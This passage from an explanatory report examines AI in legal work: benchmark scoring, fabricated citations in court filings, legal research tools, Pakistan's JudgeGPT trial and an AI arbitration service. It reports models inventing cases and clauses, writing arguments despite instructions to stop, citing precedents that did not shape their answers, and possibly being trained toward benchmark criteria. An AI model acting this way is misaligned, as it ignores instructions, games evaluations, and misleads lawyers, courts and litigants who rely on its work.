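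The way the criteria are grouped probably explains more. An agent that overlooks one of Crestview's planted problems fails at least four criteria. If an agent's only errors were missing whole problems, and it caught each of the nine with a probability of 96.3%, it would complete the task about 71% of the time. If the 57 criteria failed independently, it would complete the task about 12% of the time. The observed rate of 27% is closer to 12%. This suggests that agents often find a problem but get a detail wrong, such as the amount at stake or the recommended action, though the same rate could arise if some tasks are much harder than others.

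Based on these averages, Gemini 4 Argon misses between two and three criteria per task. It misses none in about a quarter of the tasks, so it misses an average of about three per task in the rest.

Some of those misses may be the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria a memo had met, a perfect memo graded on 62 criteria would pass only 54% of the time. A grader that wrongly passed some criteria would raise scores instead. An error rate that would hardly affect exam essay grades can therefore change an all-pass score a great deal.

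### Same tasks, different scoreboards

Other companies score models on Harvey's tasks in their own ways. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a July version with a simpler test harness, a single model grader and no special tools for producing documents. Thirteen of the 28 models tested completed no tasks. A later version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, uses three graders and adds a check for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source documents do not support. A document gets no credit if it contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* scores models on the public tasks, which now number 1,749.

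| Version | Tasks | Model graders | Best model's completed tasks | Its criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 120 private | 1 | 14.2% (Claude Fable 5) | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | 120 private | 2 | 27.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | 120 private | 3, with a hallucination check | 20.8% (Astra for Law 6.2) | 94.4% |
| Mercor | 1,749 public | 1 | 27.4% | not given |

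The hallucination check changes which models look best. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Vals AI's board, 23.3% to 16.3%, but lower on Artificial Analysis' newer board, 13.1% to 15.0%. It averaged 0.62 serious hallucinations per task, about ten times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leader, but it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%.

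The model in first place, Astra for Law, is a commercial product from OpenAI. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work, and names Harvey among the customers who will be able to build on it. OpenAI advertises the first place on Artificial Analysis' board in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Artificial Analysis ran the test, but Harvey, a potential customer for the winning model, wrote the tasks and helped revise the scoring and develop the hallucination check. An evaluation by someone with no stake in legal AI would carry more weight, though Harvey's involvement doesn't make the result wrong.

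Scores may also reflect training on the public tasks. Harvey published these tasks partly for that purpose, and Grupen and colleagues note that each criterion can serve as a reward signal. The private tasks have the same structure, so a model that has practiced on the public ones may learn which details tend to earn credit. Its score would then overstate how well it handles legal work designed by someone else, although this would not be contamination in the strict sense because the model would never have seen the private tasks. Such training might help explain why Inkling 2 Small completed 21.67% of tasks on Vals AI's board and Claude Fable 5.2 only 5.00%, though there is no direct evidence of which developers trained on the public set.

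### Is all-pass scoring too strict?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring with the example of a report that identifies eight of a deal's ten risks. They say such a report is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete." This argument is persuasive for the Crestview memo, because the buyer is paying to learn about every contract that could cause trouble, and the one the agent missed might change the price or come to light after the deal has closed.

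The criteria are not equally important, though. They include severity ratings and choices of format as well as facts and dollar amounts. A memo that finds all nine problems but fails a single formatting criterion scores zero, the same as a blank page, even though it would be more useful to a client.

Law firms also review junior lawyers' work before it goes out, and Harvey's tasks call for drafts that are ready for review. The all-pass rate is the most relevant measure for a firm that wants to send a model's work to a client unread, and by that measure even the best models are far from ready. For a firm that will review everything, the time it takes to correct a draft that meets 59 of 62 criteria matters more.

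How much time a flawed draft saves depends on the kind of error. A partner can check a wrong figure against the contract that the memo cites. If the memo leaves out a contract, the partner can't tell from reading it and may have to go back through the whole folder to find the omission. A draft that omits a single contract could therefore save very little work, even though one with three wrong figures might save hours.

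All-pass scoring without a hallucination check is too lenient in one respect. The criteria give credit for correct content, so a memo can meet all of them and still contain an invented clause. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affect which drafts lawyers prefer, and Artificial Analysis cites this as the reason for its check. A better score might require a draft to meet every criterion that could change the client's decision and to contain no serious fabrications, with smaller defects counted separately. Artificial Analysis also reports how often models miss no more than one or two criteria, which helps, but that measure counts a missed deadline the same as a formatting slip.

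Knowing how often human associates pass would also help in interpreting the models' scores. Harvey's initial results and the leaderboards that Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish compare models only with each other. The models' scores would look poor if experienced associates completed 90% of the tasks under the same rules, but if associates completed 30%, passing would require better work than clients now get. A comparison should give associates the same files as the models and no internet access, and graders shouldn't know who wrote each draft. It still wouldn't test how well they find the relevant law, which tests of legal research measure separately.

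People who can't afford a lawyer have no supervising lawyer to catch a model's mistakes, and they need different help from a model than lawyers do. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports on a test of 23 models as a first source of help with civil legal problems. The models explained the law better than they directed people to local services, and they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals. A tenant facing eviction could get a sound explanation of her rights and still not learn which nearby office would take her case.

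## Legal research and argument written with AI

Harvey's tasks give an agent a folder of documents to work from. But a lawyer preparing a brief (one side's written argument to a court) has to find the law herself and then persuade a judge who will also hear from her opponent.

Suppose the city fines an ambulance driver for entering Lincoln Park, and his lawyer wants to cite an earlier decision that let a fire engine into another park. Her argument is sound only if that decision exists, it is still good law, and the court held what she claims. The fire engine must also resemble the ambulance in the ways that mattered to that court, and she needs an answer to the city's point that its ordinance has no exceptions.

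A model drafting this argument can fail at any of these steps, and the paragraph could read equally well each time. The model may invent the decision, or cite a real one in which the driver won only because he had a permit. It may overlook that the other park banned only "private vehicles," or fail to address the city's reply.

Software can catch some of these failures. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a free lookup tool can show whether a case exists, and a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, can flag one that is no longer good law. But someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point, and spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client.

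### Invented citations

The first well-known example is Mata v. Avianca (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He imposed the fine partly because the lawyers had refused to back down. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that delay, concealment and blame-shifting still often affect how severe the consequences are.

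In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

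The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the decline may come from cases he hasn't found yet. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if those figures cover the whole database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held only 712 cases in late December 2025. In that case, he must have added more than 200 older cases since then, raising the earlier total by about a third. If the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, more than the first quarter has now.

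Even with a complete count, we could not calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody records the filings without errors. If lawyers filed twice as many AI-assisted briefs and the error rate halved, the count would stay the same. The count also omits fake citations that no court noticed. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered." Counts from different countries are also hard to compare. Charlotin finds US decisions more easily than others, and a British tracker reached 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

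Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities lawsuit contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and Judge Henry Wingate's order blocking a Mississippi law named people who were not parties to the case. Neals later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate told him that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had been issued without the usual review.

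### Real cases, bad arguments

In Leiske v. Kidd, which the Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with in November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. That account was the main problem, and a lookup tool would not have caught it because the cases were real. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

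In Harvey's tests of brief writing, which Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Unlike with a fake case, an opponent has no reason to point out that a brief conceded too much.

A careful advocate also needs to recognize when there is no good argument to make. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the legally relevant facts of a dispute and of two precedents, and asked each model for an argument, the other side's response, and a rebuttal. When the cases had relevant facts in common, the models were over 90% accurate at avoiding facts that weren't in the materials, but they often left out helpful facts they had been given. When the cases had nothing relevant in common,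 most of the models wrote an argument despite instructions to stop.

These models are now old, and a stronger model may follow an instruction to stop more reliably. But lawyers rarely give that instruction, and a lawyer who asks for the best argument that a precedent supports her client implies that such an argument exists.

A model may also cite a precedent that had little effect on its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests this on small open models by swapping the precedent and checking whether the answer changes. On questions about what a court held, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all 18 usable cases, and the most responsive of the six models changed its answer about a fifth of the time. The samples are very small, and an unchanged answer can be right if other law leads to the same result. Still, a lawyer who checks only the cited case may learn little about why the model reached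 its conclusion.

### Tools that look up the law

Legal research companies responded to invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before the model answers. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the leading products in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates apply to the 2024 versions of the products. They cover much more than invented cases, because the researchers also counted false statements about the law and citations that didn't support the point.

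Unlike that test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, measured how often lawyers make mistakes. Law firms supplied 200 US research questions with reference answers. Lawyers from one firm answered the questions without using generative AI. ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

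In a Vals AI benchmark, AI products averaged 80% for accuracy and lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question. The legal AI products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, winning by an average of 31 points and losing by an average of 9. Those figures would put the products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but their actual lead was 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated some of these numbers on a different basis, so the overall scores are a safer guide.

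The products' nine-point lead in accuracy may partly reflect how much the lawyers wrote. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost credit because their shorter answers left out elements of the reference answer that a client might not have missed. The lawyers also received fewer scores of zero. The products were helped by questions that indicated which jurisdiction to search. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the biggest sellers of legal research, did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed, so the results may overrepresent companies that expected to do well.

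Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses harder questions and stricter scoring. Practicing attorneys wrote its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. A model can search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours. Its answer counts only if it meets every criterion and every source it cites passes verification.

One public question concerns a Virginia freight company that leases two refrigerated trailers through a financing company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the freight company stops paying. Under Virginia's law on finance leases, a business that has accepted the goods must keep paying whether they work or not. A model that doesn't find this rule can easily write a convincing argument that the company shouldn't have to pay for refrigerated trailers that don't stay cold, but relying on that argument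 would put the company in default.

In the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of answers fully correct. With partial credit, it earned 85.4% of the available points. On the Vals AI leaderboard of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 questions in the private test set. Three models are one question behind. Of these, Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06.

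Looking up the law matters a great deal. Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7% when it had no tools and only one attempt at an answer. Some of that fall may come from the source check, because a model without a search tool has to recall web addresses. But its partial-credit score also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%.

Even with tools, the models sometimes gave bad citations. Across the thirteen models in the paper, 4.3% of answers met every content criterion but failed because a link was invalid or led to something other than the source named. These were about one in seven of the answers that met every content criterion.

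The models had the most trouble when sources conflicted. They got 20.4% of questions fully right when they had to reconcile several authorities, and 29.9% of the others. The gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. The lawyers in the 2025 comparison did relatively well at this kind of work, which litigation often requires because each side usually cites the cases that favor it. The newer results compare models only with each other, so they don't show how many of these questions a lawyer would get fully right.

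### What happens when people use the tools

Lawyers usually edit a model's output, so a test of the model alone may not predict the quality of the finished work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

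Newer tools improved quality more. In the trial *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, first released in 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic assignments. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model), or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments. Productivity rose on five, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students did especially well with AI on persuasive letters and on analyzing complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. The o1-preview model deepened their analysis. The researchers report that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations, but they do not report the same for o1-preview.

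A 2026 trial tested whether students who use AI still understand the law afterwards. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, including Schwarcz, gave about 100 students five sources on an unfamiliar topic and 75 minutes to summarize the rule. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI. Then, without AI, all the students took a closed-book quiz and wrote a memo. The memo had to apply the rule to new facts, recommend arguments for the client, and rebut the other side's.

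Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, reports that the students who had used Gemini wrote better summaries in less time without understanding less. They also wrote better memos. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes the better memos to a stronger grasp of the law. A simpler explanation is that the students could consult their summaries while writing the memos, and the Gemini group's summaries were better. That would still benefit a lawyer, but it wouldn't mean that AI had taught her anything.

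Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini. Many memos got slightly worse. The weakest tended to improve and the strongest to decline. Chance could explain part of that pattern, since a memo that earned a very high grade partly through luck will tend to score lower when graded again, even if it is unchanged. But this effect wouldn't lower the average grade. The researchers advise lawyers against turning to AI when they are tired or short of time, even though many will be most tempted to use it then.

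### Why a persuasive argument may still be wrong

Experts who don't know who wrote an answer often prefer the model's, as the law professors did in the study by Nyarko and colleagues. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that the 16 professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons on 40 contract law questions, and that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. This makes it less likely that the professors were just favoring longer or tidier answers.

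The professors judged answers in a subject they teach, so they were well placed to notice mistakes, while judges often read briefs on areas of law they rarely see. The questions were also the kind students might ask after class, with no client to protect and no opponent to answer. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) thinks that AI can write well-researched and logically organized appellate briefs, but that experienced appellate lawyers still have better strategic judgment and a better sense of what moves judges. Appellate judges could test his view by comparing briefs without knowing which ones AI wrote.

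Legal writing can look sound to a reader who doesn't examine it closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on models that sat the Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. When GPT-4o graded their written work, it gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. The human examining committee rated both much lower.

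More specific criteria seem to help. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 marks one required element at a time, and its marks matched the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of elements. Vals AI compares this favorably with a human figure of 83.4%, but according to the paper's notes, that is how often pairs of attorneys agreed with each other. If so, each attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, partly because their own vote counted toward it. GPT-5.4 may be a good grader, but these numbers don't show that it is better than an attorney.

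AI is also very good at persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The persuasiveness of AI-written arguments partly helps clients, since advocates are supposed to persuade. It becomes a problem when people treat it as evidence that an argument is correct, as Volokh's proposed test for AI judges does. If a model can make either side's brief sound equally convincing, a high persuasiveness score can't be used to decide who should win.

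Researchers could test whether a language model can make a weak legal argument persuasive by having it write both briefs in cases where the law clearly favors one side. Lawyers who hadn't researched the question would rate how persuasive each brief was, while others checked the citations, the descriptions of the cases, and whether the brief dealt with the strongest point against it. If the wrong side's briefs were nearly as persuasive as the right side's, judges would have good reason to check well-written AI briefs more closely.

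Checking that the sources support an argument is different from checking that the argument is correct. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes a grading scheme that separates the two checks. The grader sees only the legal materials that the model saw and decides whether they support the answer's main conclusion and its other important claims, without using the official answer or outside knowledge of the law. An answer can pass this check and still be wrong if the materials omit a later decision that changed the rule. In court, the opposing lawyer would normally find and cite that decision, but many people who represent themselves wouldn't know to look for it.

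## AI in working courts and arbitration

Most of the tests so far measured models on work nobody relied on. Since 2024, trial judges in Pakistan have used a chatbot in real cases. Since late 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has offered a service in which a model drafts the decision and an arbitrator finalizes it. A Pakistani judge can ask for help with one paragraph, whereas the arbitrator starts from the model's analysis of the whole dispute. Much more depends on whether the arbitrator notices the model's mistakes.

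### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and tested it in a randomized trial. The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. All of them had volunteered.

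JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the software turns it into search terms and searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which the researchers split into passages of about 1,000 tokens. It ranks the passages by keyword match and adds the top ten to the judge's question. The model answers from these passages and from what it learned in training, with footnotes that open the source text. Hidden instructions tell it to cite only the cases it has received.

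Keyword matching works well for a question about a numbered section of the penal code. But if a judge describes a problem in words that the relevant opinion doesn't use, the search may miss that opinion, and the model then has to answer from ten passages that are less useful.

The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. The largest group got JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six evening lectures and practical assignments on using the tool and checking its output. This group started in three waves. The second group got JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law. The control group got only the generic course, so that the researchers would not mistake the benefit of attending a course for an effect of the tool.

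| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, first wave | 487 | Yes | March 2024 |
| Targeted training, second wave | 492 | Yes | September 2024 |
| Targeted training, third wave | 218 | Yes | February 2025 |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | February 2025 |
| Generic training only | 182 | No | February 2025 |

### What judges asked for

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT much more than generic training did. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. Across the trial as a whole, the number of users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts.

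About 55% of the control judges said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. Targeted training raised that share by 13 percentage points overall. Among the groups that started together in February 2025, the difference was about 8 points and could easily be due to chance.

In the chat logs, about 40% of the average judge's conversations included a general legal question, 17% a request to improve existing text, and 15% a request to write something new. In about 8%, the judge asked how a particular case should be decided. One judge described two brothers disputing who owned a business after their father's death, and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

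JudgeGPT is meant to leave decisions to judges, and Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat it as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most use. But they also classified each conversation by the role the judge gave the tool, and in a substantial minority, about 18%, the judge handed over the decision, the reasoning or the writing of an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts.

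Targeted training led judges to use models more for improving and summarizing text they supplied, and less for open-ended legal questions. The course had warned that models are especially likely to make things up when a question isn't tied to a specific law or precedent. Answers to such questions also take longer to check. A judge can check grammar edits to his own order in a minute by comparing the two versions. But when a judge asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit, as one did, checking the answer requires the same legal research the judge was trying to avoid.

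### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes case counts for each district and year, not for each judge. So Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with larger shares resolved more cases that year than their own past and the national trend would predict. In simplified form, their equation is:

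cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of judges trained (2024 only) + controls

With all the controls, the estimate of β is 9,239. In the median district, 20% of judges had received the training, which implies 0.20 × 9,239, or about 1,848, more cases resolved a year, 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and it was far larger than nearly all the estimates they got by randomly reshuffling the treatment 1,000 times. Judges with access did not report working longer hours, so extra effort does not seem to explain the result.

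Even so, the effect is suspiciously large. If a fifth of a district's judges raised its output by 6.3%, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate the gain at 38.5 cases a month per judge, on top of 115. But the first-wave judges sent only about 28 prompts a month each from March to August 2024, so each prompt would have had to produce, on average, more than one extra resolved case. A judge can reuse a template many times, and the course may have taught other ways to save time, but the gain still seems too large for so little use.

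There may also be an error in the data. An appendix table lists the average share of a district's judges who were trained as 1.68 and the maximum as 48, but a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake may be confined to that table. However, the estimate of 9,239 has a standard error, which measures how much chance could have moved it, of only about 600. If the shares varied as little as the main text implies, a rough calculation puts the standard error nearer 9,000, which would make the estimate compatible with no effect. If the equation used the impossible values, a few extreme districts could be producing the result.

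An alternative version of the analysis uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges, which reduces the influence of extreme values. The result is still positive but less certain, falling just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Its size is even harder to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of trained judges would add about 15,000 cases a year, half of an average district's total.

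National swings in case counts make all these estimates fragile. Pakistan's courts closed 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The average district therefore closed about 14,000 more cases in the year of the trial than in the year before, many times the effect the researchers were looking for. Their equation subtracts the same national change from every district, although the number of closed cases would normally rise more in a large district than in a small one. If large districts had more exposure to JudgeGPT, some of their ordinary growth would look like an effect of the tool.

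Randomization gives less protection against bias in the district comparison than in the comparison of individual judges. According to the trial's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and those who got access first were chosen randomly. But the number of sign-ups in each district was not random, and courts with many keen volunteers might have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences beforehand between districts with more and less exposure, which is somewhat reassuring.

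The case counts also don't distinguish the effect of the tool from the effect of the training, because they end in December 2024, two months before the generic-training and control arms began. Ash and Mehmood named case disposal rates as an outcome when they registered the trial, but the researchers added the district analysis later, when the court records became available.

The courts may well have become faster, but the 6.3% figure is too uncertain for a justice ministry to budget on. The researchers also estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves about $38.50, mostly in judges' salaries. That estimate depends on the 6.3% figure, so it is too uncertain to budget on as well.

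### Were the decisions right?

Faster decisions are an improvement only if they are about as good as before. The trial's two indirect signs of quality are both mildly favorable.

One is appeals, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases across districts. The estimated change in the median district is a drop of about 0.17 per 1,000. This could be chance (p = 0.08), and it is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. A change this small would also be weak evidence about correctness, because people who lose unfairly may lack the money or the hope to appeal. These appeals stay within the district courts, and it will take years to learn whether the High Courts overturn more of the decisions.

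The other sign comes from opinions written before and after the trial, which judges submitted as part of their courses. GPT-5-mini compared pairs of earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It chose the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers each rated 90 pairs, and their choices matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as they matched each other's (73%).

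This is a reasonable check on the grader, but the result covers only 259 judges and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 42% also means the control judges' later opinions looked worse than their earlier ones, which explains part of the gap. Length and readability hardly changed. References to statutes and precedents fell by an estimated three or so, compared with an average of seven in the control group, but the margin of error includes no change.

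Nobody reread the case files to check whether the judges had found the facts correctly and applied the right law, and a clearer opinion can still reach the wrong result. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of increased gender or religious bias in the opinions' language, but they accept that the decisions could still be biased.

### Arbitration that starts from a model's draft

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it, and courts will enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA has since expanded the service to commercial disputes. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* reports that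 the association trained a model on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples.

Suppose a subcontractor claims that a builder owes her $40,000 for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she files online and pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, she gets her money back, and the case moves to the ordinary procedure if their contract requires arbitration through the association.

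If he agrees, the two sides submit their arguments and evidence in turn. The model summarizes the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and both sides can correct the summaries. The software also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and the arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest.

From this point, the subcontractor and the builder see only the final award. The model identifies the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyzes each one for the arbitrator to comment on, and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft before signing it.

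The American Arbitration Association describes the model's role in two ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to have the AI arbitrator "make a preliminary decision." Its page for users, *AI Arbitrator*, states that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own." The two statements are compatible, but the rules better describe the position of the human arbitrator, who has a complete answer from the AI before writing anything final.

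That page advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and a 20% to 25% faster resolution. It has no figures on how often the draft awards are correct or how often arbitrators change the outcome. The association's claims about time also differ. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports its claim that cases can take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of about 44% at the midpoints. Under the rules, a case in which everyone used the full time allowed would take at least nine weeks. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, so any earlier claims about its speed cannot have come from finished cases.

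### Rules for judges who use AI

Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts issued interim guidance that permits such use but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. Judges and staff remain accountable for work they do with AI, and the guidance recommends that they verify its output independently.

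The judiciary of England and Wales gives similar advice in guidance it updated in October 2025. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They may find AI useful for summarizing text, but the guidance recommends against using it for legal analysis, or for research that produces new information they cannot verify. Many of the Pakistani judges' conversations would have fit this advice poorly, because general legal questions were the most common use of JudgeGPT.

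Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references and keep decisions under human oversight. Brazil has gone further, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in three countries and is unrelated to the Pakistani trial. Brazilian courts may not use AI to predict reoffending from personality traits, and other uses classed as high-risk require safeguards.

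The European Union's AI Act also sorts uses by risk. Its high-risk category includes systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It covers similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, but not purely administrative tasks such as anonymizing judgments. JudgeGPT and the AI arbitrator would probably both count as high-risk if courts or arbitrators used them in the EU. The duties for such systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

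Those duties include human oversight, and the Act requires developers to design for it with the danger of over-reliance in mind. This is sensible, because giving a human the final say achieves little if the human usually accepts the machine's output.

### Does human review catch the errors?

Evidence from other fields is discouraging. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked participants to classify images in a mock medical task with help from a biased AI system. Participants repeated the system's errors and kept making them after the help stopped. Judges and arbitrators have more training for their task than these volunteers had, so the size of the effect may be different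 for them.

Lawyers spotted errors in two US federal judges' AI-assisted rulings in July 2025. They had an advantage over most reviewers because they had the published rulings and knew the cases well.

The AAA's process uses the parties' knowledge in a similar way, but only at the beginning. If the model's summary leaves out the email in which the builder approved the extra work, the subcontractor will probably notice. But she never sees the model's analysis, so she cannot object if it misreads the contract's notice clause. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. His pay is whatever remains of the $2,500 after the association's fees, which discourages him from working through the file from scratch.

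Even a careful reader of the draft would miss some errors. If the order of the evidence affected the model's decision, as it affected GPT-4o's in the Polish cases, the draft could still give good reasons for that decision. Arbitrators would be more likely to notice such an error if they formed their own view of the evidence before reading the draft, though this would take up some of the time the tool saves.

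How often arbitrators change the drafts doesn't show whether their review works. If they altered only 2% of outcomes, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be approving almost anything. The association could test their review by giving them closed cases with drafts that contain deliberate mistakes, such as a misread clause or a missing exhibit, and counting how many they correct. It should also include sound drafts, because a reviewer who rewrites everything would catch every planted mistake but might introduce new ones.

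The Pakistani trial suggests that training can help by steering people toward tasks whose results they can check. It does not show how much they checked, because the logins and chat histories the researchers analyzed record what a judge asked but not whether he opened the footnotes or looked up the law before signing the order.

An appeal can correct a judge's mistake but usually not an arbitrator's. After an award, the subcontractor has ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. US courts set awards aside only on very narrow grounds, which normally don't include misreading a contract.

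## Simple matrix games

In tests of strategic play, a tester can use a payoff table, or matrix, to calculate the best choice against a given opponent. When lawyers disagree about whether an arbitrator misread a contract, by contrast, often nobody can prove either side right.

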